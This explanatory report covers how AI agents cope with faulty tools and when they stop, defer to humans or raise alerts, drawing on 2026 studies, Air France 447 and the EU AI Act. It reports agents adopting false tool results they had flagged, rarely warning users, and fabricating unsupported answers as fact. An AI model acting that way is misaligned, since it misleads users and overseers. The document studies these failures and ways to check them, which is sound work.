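Many agents that use the same rule can also act like a market. If thousands of shops used the same forecast and stopped following it at the same threshold, they might all turn to one backup supplier on the same morning and overwhelm it. Trading firms had this problem in 2010, when each firm's pause was reasonable but together the pauses left the market without buyers. An operator with many agents can stagger their thresholds or switch them over in groups, as long as each agent's exposure limits hold in the meantime.

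## Whether language-model agents stop on their own

Exposure limits and kill switches act on an agent from outside. A language-model agent might need them less, because it can read a tool's output and judge whether that output makes sense. To stop relying on a degraded tool without outside intervention, the agent has to notice that a result is bad, keep that result out of its answer, and stop calling the tool if the bad results continue. Four studies from September to November 2026 tested these abilities and found that agents often had one but lacked the next, using results they had doubted and continuing to query sources they had called useless.

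### Noticing a bad result

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, broke one tool call partway through a longer task and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The 24 tasks ran in simulated systems such as a file store, a trading account and a travel-booking service. The study tested six models, with one reasoning model and one ordinary model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it acts.

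In some of the 1,920 trials the tool returned an explicit error because it had timed out, had disappeared or no longer accepted one of its parameters. In others it returned a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A separate model, which was not told whether there was a fault, labelled whether the agent reacted to a problem in its next message. Its labels matched a human reader's in 86% of the cases that both labelled.

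| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The rates for the three types of error message were within a point of one another, although each type calls for a different response. This suggests that agents react to the presence of an error message, regardless of its type. A wrong value comes with no error message, so the agent has to detect it by comparing it with something it already knows, such as the size of a fuel tank.

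Agents complained about 58.8% of the wrong results but also about 26.8% of the correct ones, so a complaint multiplies the odds that a result is wrong by only about 2.2 (58.8 / 26.8). In the shop, a single wrong order multiplies the odds that the forecast has degraded by 4.

Reasoning models did no better than ordinary models. On matched trials, they flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. The gap in flagging may be partly an artefact, since a reasoning model could notice a fault while thinking and not mention it afterwards. The gap was clearest in the Qwen pair, and three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule.

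An instruction to check every result didn't help either. Kraishan added one to the prompts of the two Claude models, and the share of wrong values they flagged went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In an earlier study, a short warning helped models judging one result at a time. It may be harder to notice a fault while carrying out a plan.

### Using a result despite doubts

Yang and colleagues tested how agents respond to false results from three tools. The agents answered 418 factual questions with a web search, summarized documents from reports by a second model, and solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers changed only the part of a result that affected the answer. For example, a search for Germany's chancellor would return the name of Olaf Scholz, who had left office.

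The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the false content reached the agent's final answer, out of the runs in which the tool returned it. The *override rate* is the same share, counting only items that the model usually got right without the tool. With plausible errors, the averages for 14 models were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
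| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model's summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The averages hide large differences between models. For code execution, the adoption rate was 5% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 60% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Adopting a false result is sometimes reasonable. An agent searches because it may not know the answer, and a working code tool is more reliable than a model's own arithmetic. But GPT-5.4-mini solved 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided and all of them with a working tool. By the break-even formula, it should drop the tool once the chance of a wrong result exceeds about 7%.

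Models sometimes adopted tool results even when there were strong reasons to doubt them. When the code tool's answer was off by a factor of between 2 and 101, models still adopted it 24.5% of the time. They also adopted 12.6% of search answers that belonged to a different question, such as "11" when asked for the chancellor's name. Among smaller arithmetic errors, they adopted 51% of answers with the right sign and 16% of those with the wrong sign.

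Many of these agents had noticed the problem. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs where they went on to adopt a false code result. Some of those conflicts were about rounding or formatting, but the models also wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results warned the user.

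When Yang and colleagues put the false number in the user's message instead of returning it from a tool call, the adoption rate for arithmetic across six models fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. Models adopted false search results about as often either way. The arithmetic comparison changes more than where the number appears, because a model without the tool has to do its own arithmetic, but it does show that these models could reject the number.

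More capable models had the same weakness in a smaller search test with 90 questions:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are lower than the 56.4% average in the main test, but they are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 is 14% to 55%.

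### Prompts, labels and training

The most useful remedy was an instruction to look for independent evidence whenever a result conflicted with what the agent knew. In six models, it cut the adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for summaries and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. Accuracy with correct results hardly changed. An instruction to compare each result with prior knowledge cut adoption further for search and summaries, but it also made agents reject correct results. Their accuracy with a working search tool fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

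Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.3%. Further training on pairs of answers, with the one that resisted the false result marked as better, lowered adoption in three models by 1 to 5 points. But further training of GPT-OSS-20B on successful examples, including some that resisted false results, raised its adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%.

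The models' internal activity contained a much clearer signal. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on it, using only runs in which the agent had accepted the code tool's answer. It separated correct from false answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 in each of three models. Changing the activity was less successful. A small change made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false results, but a large one reduced its accuracy from 100% to 10% when the tool's result was correct.

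### Partial data and invented answers

Agents can also go wrong by basing a new answer on faulty data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. They graded each final answer as correct, an honest failure, or a *fabrication*, in which the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

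Across 2,100 runs, 45.6% of answers were correct, 37.1% were honest failures and 17.3% were fabrications. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often, but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, so an agent's success rate is a poor predictor of how it fails.

Agents fabricated most often when a tool returned only part of its data: 38.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total, when the real total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, because the agent added the rows correctly and just didn't notice that some were missing.

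To check that the content of the result was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues used the same tool and fault timing and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. A tool that can't return complete data should therefore return an error.

Asking agents to be honest reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not reduce it when the data was partial, since an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. Having agents act without first writing out their reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6%. This is compatible with Kraishan's finding on reasoning models, because the ordinary models in that study were also told to work step by step.

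Kaynar and colleagues then added a checking system that ran on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worked as follows:

1. Once an error had appeared, the checking model read each of the agent's steps and could send a correction.
2. When the agent submitted an answer, ordinary code checked whether its figures appeared in the tool results, and recalculated simple totals and averages.
3. If the answer passed, the checking model decided whether it addressed the original question.
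4. An agent whose answer failed a check could revise it once.

Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of this gain may have come from the stronger model's advice rather than the checks. But using code for the checks did matter. An earlier version that asked the model whether an answer was fabricated rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

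The system helped least with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, it never stepped in because no error had appeared. Checking the answer against the tool results doesn't help either, since the sum of half a table matches the half that was returned. Catching missing data would require a completeness check, such as comparing the number of rows received with the number in the source.

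### Leaving a failed source

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, by several of the researchers who compared misleading evidence with none, examines whether agents leave a search tool that keeps returning useless results. The agents answered HotpotQA questions from a small library of ten paragraphs and could take eight actions per question, including the final answer. Whenever the source failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. The main tests used six patterns:

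- the source always works
- the source always fails
- the first result is bad, and later ones are normal
- the first two results are bad, and later ones are normal
- the first three results are bad, and later ones are normal
- the first two results are normal, and all later ones are bad

Neither always leaving after one bad result nor never leaving works well for all six.

After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result was useful or useless. They asked in a copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't influence what the agent did next. Every model with recorded judgments labelled a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most could also recognize a good result. The main exception was Search-R1, a model trained to use search, which labelled 89% of normal results useless.

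These judgments rarely led the agents to stop. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and nearly always searched until they ran out of actions on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 had five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It got 114 of them right when the researchers forced it to answer, but when left alone it used up its actions on 282.

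To test whether the agents kept searching because they expected it to help, the researchers asked three of the smaller models, again on a copy, how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering immediately. The models' estimates were wrong in different directions and did not explain their behavior. Llama-3.1-8B rated answering as the better choice at 595 points but answered at only 32 of them.

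### The time-matched contrast

An agent that does stop may not be responding to the evidence. If a source fails from the start, the number of bad results rises with the number of steps, so an agent that always answers at step six will appear to respond to a long run of failures. The study separates the two with a *time-matched contrast*, which compares decisions at the same step:

Δ = (chance of answering if every result so far was useless) − (chance of answering if the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

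Here "useful" and "useless" are the agent's own judgments. Suppose an agent has seen five results. If it answers 40% of the time when all five were useless, and 10% of the time when the second was useful, Δ is 0.30. An agent that stops at a fixed step has a Δ of zero. A negative Δ means the agent answers more often after finding something useful.

A negative value can therefore reflect sensible behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent responds to repeated failure. Without help, the four open models had values between −0.11 and −0.02. A separate analysis that allowed for earlier useful results found that each additional useless result lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by 1 or 2 percentage points.

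### Permission, budgets and stated rules

Perhaps the agents lacked some piece of information. The researchers added several kinds to the prompt, and these changed when the agents stopped more than what they responded to:

- **Permission to answer from memory.** This had little effect on two of the smaller models. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier but indiscriminately. When the source would have recovered after three bad results, it answered before seeing any normal result on 55% of questions.
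- **A stated budget.** The prompt gave permission to answer from memory, stated the limit of eight actions, and explained that an unanswered question counted as wrong. A counter showed how many actions remained. With a failing source, the three smaller models gave between 51% and 79% of their answers on the last action.
- **A stated rule.** The prompt told agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it even partly, with a Δ of 0.09 and 0.08.
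- **A running count.** Three models saw their own count of useless results at every step. They still didn't stop more often as it rose.

Agents had more reason to abandon the main search tool when they had a backup that always worked. When the main tool was failing, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by the fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17%.

A reasoning mode also made Qwen3-32B stop earlier, but did not make its stops depend on the evidence. When the source had failed permanently, the mode raised the share of questions the model answered from 11% to 97%. But the model also answered 47% of questions before seeing a normal result when the source would have recovered after two bad results. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stops depended partly on the evidence without prompting.

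### A stopping rule in the harness

The *harness* is the ordinary software around a language model that passes it tool results and limits what it can do. In the study's main remedy, the harness applies the stopping rule. After each result, it copies the conversation and asks the agent in that copy whether the result was useful. After five "useless" replies in a row, the harness removes the search actions, so the agent can only answer.

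The researchers chose five by testing on separate questions. The failure patterns help explain why it works. If all six patterns are equally likely, a source whose first result is bad has a one in four chance of never recovering. That chance rises to one in three after two bad results and one in two after three, and after four the source cannot recover. A working source can also return an unhelpful paragraph, so it makes sense to wait for a fifth bad result.

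The table shows the percentage of correct answers averaged over the six patterns.

| Model | No help | Stated budget | Stated rule | Enforced rule | Budget and enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 52.6 | 57.2 | 57.8 |

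The enforced rule also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 gained about two points, but it was tested on only 100 questions, so the gain could be chance. The open models' gains persisted on 300 new questions and were larger on FEVER, where a random guess is right half the time.

A stated budget did about as well as the enforced rule for three of the four models in the table, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers still prefer the rule because, with a budget, when a model stops depends on the deadline. When they doubled the limit to 16 actions, the three smaller models with a stated budget typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. With a failing source, Qwen3-8B made 12.0 tool calls per question instead of 5.8, and its success fell slightly. Under the enforced rule, it still answered at the sixth action.

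This advantage matters only if calls take money or time. The researchers acknowledge that waiting for a known deadline otherwise does no harm. The rule also adds a model call each time the agent is asked about a result. If the penalty for each call is 0.05 of the value of a correct answer, Qwen3-8B scores 0.27 with the stated budget and only 0.07 with the enforced rule. A version with less overhead searches the agent's reasoning for phrases that describe a result as useless. Combined with the budget, it scores 0.29.

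Part of the gain also comes from making agents answer at all. The researchers replaced the agent's judgments with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" judgments the same. The random judgments produced about three quarters of the rule's gain for Qwen2.5-7B and half of it for Llama-3.1-8B, but only a fifth for Qwen3-8B. Most of the forced answers were wrong. When the smaller models answered after five useless results, they were right 15% to 17% of the time. The test gives no credit for admitting that the search failed, which a user might prefer to a guess.

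The rule lowered success when the source recovered after five bad results, because it forced an answer just before the useful evidence arrived. Success fell from 41.0% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.7% to 29.0% for Qwen3-32B. The right threshold therefore depends on how long a source's faults usually last.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better with a stated price for each call than with the enforced rule. Its success rate on 200 questions was 66.3% with the price and 61.1% with the rule. The runs with a price had fixes for badly formatted replies that the earlier runs lacked, which may explain some of the difference. The model also answered regardless of the evidence, so its success might not carry over to other patterns of failure.

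### The model or the harness

For now, the harness is a better place for the stopping rule than the model. An operator can test a rule written in ordinary code, keep it when the model changes, and rely on it to work the same way under any prompt. Training may eventually teach models to stop when the evidence warrants it, but it hadn't taught Search-R1 to do so. When its source was failing, Search-R1 used its entire search budget on 45% of questions.

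The harness still needs a measure of quality, but it doesn't have to rely on the agent's opinion. A program that marked a result useless when it contained less than a quarter of the question's main words did about as well in these tests. That works for irrelevant text, but the program would accept a false answer to the right question.

The agent's own judgment has a similar limit, because a rule that counts useless results won't respond to false ones that look useful. If flags are independent, an agent that flags 97% of bad results reaches five flags in a row after about 5.5 results on average. At the 58.8% rate Kraishan found for plausible wrong values, it would take about 32 results, so an agent with eight actions would usually run out of actions first. To catch false results, the harness needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a second source, test queries with known answers or the outcomes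 of earlier decisions.

The model should probably keep part of the decision. A fixed count doesn't account for whether the agent knows the answer or has a better source, and Qwen3-32B was right to switch to the backup tool after one bad result. A harness can let the model stop early and enforce only the latest point at which it must stop.

None of the four studies tested Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models as agents. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol, but only to label data. In its tests of whether agents leave, the most capable agent, Claude Sonnet 5, also came closest to stopping based on the evidence, so newer models may do better. An operator can test this by making a search tool fail on purpose and comparing how often the agent stops at the same step after different histories.

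## Handing the decision to a human

When a harness forces an agent to stop using a signal, something else has to make the decision. That can be the automatic fallback or a person. Passing the decision to a person is called *escalation*. A person can phone the supplier, read the news or recognize a situation that no rule covers. But people also cost money, sleep, get tired and make mistakes, so escalation is not always safer.

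### When asking beats the fallback

Suppose the shop has a buyer who can decide an order when the agent asks. Let *m* be the chance that the buyer gets this particular order right, *f* the fallback's chance, and *q* the chance that the buyer answers before the order is due. If no answer arrives, the agent uses the fallback. With a loss of *L* for a wrong order and a cost of *c* for interrupting the buyer, asking is worthwhile if

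*q*(*m* − *f*)*L* > *c*

Last year's sales are right 75% of the time. If the buyer is right 95% of the time and answers 90% of requests in time, asking saves an average of 0.18 units per everyday order and 3.6 units on the large seasonal order, where a mistake costs 20. If each interruption costs 0.2 units, the agent should ask only about the seasonal order. At night, when the buyer might answer only 4% of requests in time, it shouldn't ask about that order either.

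When a buyer gets too many questions, they answer later, think less about each order and put off other work, so *q* and *m* fall while *c* rises. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) builds this congestion into the decision. In its model, the cost of deferring a case, *M*, is the reviewer's time plus the expected cost of making other cases wait. As with a fixed escalation cost, the system should defer when its chance of being right is below 1 − *M*/*E*, where *E* is the cost of an error.

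For example, suppose a reviewer finishes one case per round with probability *μ*, each waiting case adds a loss of *w* per round, and no more cases arrive. Adding a case to a queue of *b* then increases the total loss from waiting by *w*(*b* + 1)/*μ*. With *w* = 0.01 and *μ* = 0.5, the increase is 0.02 units if the queue is empty and 0.20 if nine cases are waiting. If a review adds a loss of 0.1 units and an error adds a loss of 1, the system should defer cases on which it is less than 88% accurate when the queue is empty, but only those below 70% when nine are waiting. The system can't defer any cases when the queue is full.

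A system of this kind learns whether its answer was right only when it defers a case to a reviewer. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it start with a pessimistic estimate of its own accuracy, so that it asks often at first and less often as evidence builds up. Their model also assumes that the reviewer is always right, but real reviewers make mistakes.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* is a way of training a system to choose which cases to pass to a person who can also be wrong. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule, which is to defer when

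P(person is right | this case) ≥ P(model is right | this case)

A model should hand a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right, by enough to justify any time, effort or money that asking takes. The model's uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason to ask. A model that is 60% sure should keep a case that the person would get right only 55% of the time, while a model that is 90% sure should hand over a case that the person would get right 99% of the time.

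The shop's forecast is right with probability 0.90 − 0.30*b*, where *b* is the probability that it has degraded. If a buyer is right 80% of the time and costs nothing to ask, the agent should hand over the decision once *b* passes one third, before it would have switched to last year's sales at one half. But if each question costs 0.06 units, the agent should never ask this buyer, because using last year's sales is then better than asking. The buyer must also be right 80% of the time when the forecast has degraded, and one who normally relies on the same forecast may do much worse.

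### When the person's reliability changes

People's accuracy can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple photographs dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

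The extension treats the person's chance of being right as changing over time rather than fixed. A neural network estimates that chance from the case, how far the person is into the working session, and whether their most recent checked answer was right. The table compares the extension with a standard system that ignores time.

| Task and measure | Standard rule | Time-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
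| Photographs, annotator with the largest gain, accuracy | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, annotator with the smallest gain, accuracy | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients, AUROC | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients, AUROC | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Abusive tweets, person steadily declines, accuracy | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Abusive tweets, person improves with practice, accuracy | 93.0% | 93.9% |

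All the people in these tests were simulated. For the photographs, Mou and colleagues based the simulation on the accuracy of three real annotators over time. For the X-rays, they based it on a study of tired trainee radiologists, but exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. They made up the patterns for the tweets. When they replayed the three annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

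Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Removing all feedback about the person's answers lowered the score on the photographs by at most 0.36 points, so an operator who knows that reviewers tire before lunch may get much of the benefit from a simple timetable. Feedback mattered more when the simulated person did not follow the usual pattern.

In the simulations, the person's accuracy depends only on the time, not on the difficulty of the case. This is an important omission because tiredness may do more harm on difficult cases, which are the ones an agent is most likely to pass on. The system can also measure the person's accuracy only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring, it can't detect that the person has recovered.

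Mou and colleagues assume that the model's side of the comparison stays the same, but a degraded signal changes it. If the shop's agent still rates its forecast as 90% accurate, it will take ordering back from a tired buyer just when its own decisions are at their worst. The agent has to update both sides of the rule, and an operator should let the person overrule the agent.

### Asking before the irreversible step

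The learning-to-defer rule compares leaving an open decision to the agent with handing it to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that an agent working through a series of steps can lose the chance to hand over a decision while it is still open. A person can recover the most before the agent commits to an action, and less as the consequences build up.

In the seasonal order example, asking a buyer who is right 95% of the time before placing the order, instead of using last year's sales, saves 4 units on average. If the agent has already ordered last year's quantity, and a buyer who finds a mistake can recover only 4 of the 20 units by reselling stock, asking saves at most 1 unit on average, because the order is wrong 25% of the time. The risk of a mistake is the same in both cases, so when deciding whether to escalate, the agent should consider how much a person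 could still change as well as the risk. It should therefore ask before the irreversible step, even if waiting would make it more certain that it needs help.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral at each step, but to a larger language model rather than a person. In simulated household tasks and grid mazes, a smaller model proposed each action and deferred to the larger one if its uncertainty was above a threshold. Deferring about 15% of steps matched the larger model's performance. On the household tasks, Qwen3-80B with help from GPT-5.2 succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone and 77.0% when the smaller model deferred at random. Much of the gain therefore came from getting help at all, and less came from choosing the right steps. The threshold did not depend on whether a step was reversible, and no person could answer so many questions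 so quickly.

### Air France 447

A handover can also come too suddenly for the person to take over effectively. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigation agency, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting.

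| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A co-pilot takes the controls and soon begins to pull the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The plane hits the sea |

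In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot mostly kept the nose up. Every speed display had recovered from the original fault within about a minute, but by then the plane was already outside the range in which it could keep flying.

The plane's computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message on the crew's display reported this. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a change in the flight-control rules. One gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have encouraged the pilots to fear flying too fast. Both co-pilots noticed the speed problem, but neither called for the procedure to deal with it, which they had never practised at high altitude. BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for lost speed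 readings either.

The stall warning also depended on the speed readings. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, although the plane was still stalled, and came back when the co-pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose. At least twice he responded by pulling up again, which silenced it. An alarm that depends on the signal whose failure it is meant to guard against can therefore encourage the wrong action.

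BEA expected a crew to stabilize the flight path before looking for the cause. An automated agent should do the equivalent before it hands the decision to a human, if it can. The shop's agent can hold the seasonal order and base everyday orders on last year's sales while the buyer finds out what has happened.

### Alert load and alert fatigue

Even a well-designed handover fails if the person has stopped paying attention to alerts. Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 signals, checks each one every hour, and sets each alarm to give an average of one false alert per 1,000 checks. That rate seems low for a single signal, but 24,000 checks a day produce an average of 24 false alerts. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, staff spend four hours a day on them.

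Suppose also that each signal degrades once a year. The staff then receive about 2.7 real alerts a day, and only one alert in ten is real. Setting the alarms to one false alert per 10,000 checks would cut the false alerts to 2.4 a day, so just over half the alerts would be real. For a signal like the shop's forecast with hourly outcomes, the stricter CUSUM threshold would delay detection by about seven hours.

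Alerts also bunch together. With an average of one false alert an hour, two or more arrive in about a quarter of all hours, even if the alerts are independent. Often they share a cause. If 200 signals come through one network connection, a single fault can set off 200 alarms. Monitoring software should group these into one alert about the connection, so that a person has one problem to solve.

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore or distrust alerts after too many false or unimportant ones. Knight Capital's staff didn't generally read the automated emails that could have warned them. On Air France 447, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. In earlier incidents with faulty speed readings, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising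 and irrelevant. BEA suggests that when warnings sound without any danger, pilots may be less likely to trust a warning they almost never hear.

The Air France crew also had to deal with surprise, darkness and the noise of ice, so the accident can't show how much of their silence was due to alerts. Neither case shows how many false alerts a day people can tolerate. An operator can measure this by occasionally adding test alerts about known faults and recording how many the staff handle correctly, and how quickly. If the share handled correctly falls as the daily number of alerts rises, the staff are getting too many.

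### Finding faults without an alert

Too few alerts cause a different problem, because people who see an agent succeed repeatedly check it less. One regular user of AI interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

A follow-up experiment tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one had a silent defect but passed the checks provided, and one failed the checks and came with a comment identifying its defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

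Participants caught 38.9% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards, so an explicit warning about one mistake did not, on average, help them find the next. It may have helped briefly, since participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, there were only 12 people in the first group and six in the second, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants fixing the silent defect. The gap remained after adjusting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

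Participants rarely missed a defect because they did no extra checking. In 65 of the 71 cases with a recorded result, they went beyond the required checks. They tested something relevant to the task's requirements in only 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognized it in 30, and fixed it in 26. Two more participants fixed a defect by other means.

One task shows why extra checking often failed. The agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the mistake. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Alerting a reviewer to the specific assumption in doubt might therefore help more than asking them to check the work in general, though the experiment didn't test this.

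The participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An operator should therefore choose reviewers who know the subject and give them enough time. But the tasks were short and had no real consequences, so people may check more carefully at work.

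### What an alert should contain

A good alert gives the person enough to act on without having to reconstruct what happened. The shop's agent could send the buyer the following:

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 8 of the last 18 orders based on the forecast were wrong, compared with about 2 expected from a healthy forecast |
| Last known good time | 3 March, when the CUSUM score was last at zero |
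| Action already taken | Everyday orders now use last year's sales, and the seasonal order is on hold |
| Deadline | The supplier needs the seasonal order by 5 p.m. on Friday |
| Default | If nobody answers by then, the agent will order last year's quantity |

The evidence should include the individual orders, so that the buyer can see whether all eight mistakes fell in one holiday week. The buyer can use the last known good time to decide which earlier decisions to review. For a CUSUM, that time is when the statistic was last zero, which is also the best estimate of when the decline began if the assumed error rates are right. For a price feed, it would be the last time the price agreed with an independent source.

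The agent should list its own actions because the person may otherwise repeat or undo them. On Air France 447, one co-pilot switched the source of the other's speed display just before the original source recovered, which prolonged the false reading.

The deadline should leave time to investigate, but it must fall while an answer can still change the outcome, which may be long before the loss becomes visible. The agent should try a second person well before the deadline. The default matters most when the alert goes unread. If Venus Protocol's default had been to stop new loans against LUNA when its price could not be confirmed, it would have lost far less in the four hours before its team noticed. Continuing as before is a reasonable default only if a few more mistakes would be minor and reversible.

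### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will make some of this a legal requirement for *high-risk* systems, which include software for hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients. An agent that orders stock for a shop would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. The system must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

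Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organizations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and they must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A fall in accuracy doesn't trigger this duty unless it creates such a risk, and the Act sets no numerical threshold. Deployers must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that they control it. This limit may exclude much of the data in an outside supplier's feed.

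These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. As of early December 2026, deployers have about a year before the first of these duties applies.

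## What to do after an alarm, and when to resume

Until someone answers an alert, the agent must decide how to handle the next order. Its options range from checking outcomes more often to stopping work. Milder responses need less evidence, because they do little harm if the signal turns out to be sound.

### From extra checks to a halt

Suppose the shop normally checks the outcome of one order in five. Two errors in a row raise the CUSUM score from zero to 2.77, well below the alarm threshold of 6.91, but the agent could start checking every order at that point. The alarm then comes after about 13 more orders instead of 66 if the forecast has degraded, and the shop has made a few unnecessary checks if it hasn't.

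When the signal is a number, the agent can also give it less weight. If the forecast and last year's sales are unbiased and have independent errors, each should be weighted in inverse proportion to its variance. If last year's sales typically miss by 10 items, a forecast that typically misses by 5 should get 80% of the weight, and one that misses by 20 should get 20%. In the second case, the blend typically misses by about 8.9 items, slightly better than last year's sales alone. Blending handles bias less well, because a forecast that is 50 items too high still adds 10 items to every order at a weight of 20%.

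A stronger response is worthwhile when *b*, the probability that the forecast has degraded, exceeds *c* / (*c* + *s*), where *c* is the extra cost per order if the forecast is healthy and *s* is the saving per order if it has degraded. The table assumes that a second supplier's forecast is right 85% of the time and costs 0.05 units per order, and it counts an order the agent never places as a mistake. The figures for the cap are also only illustrative.

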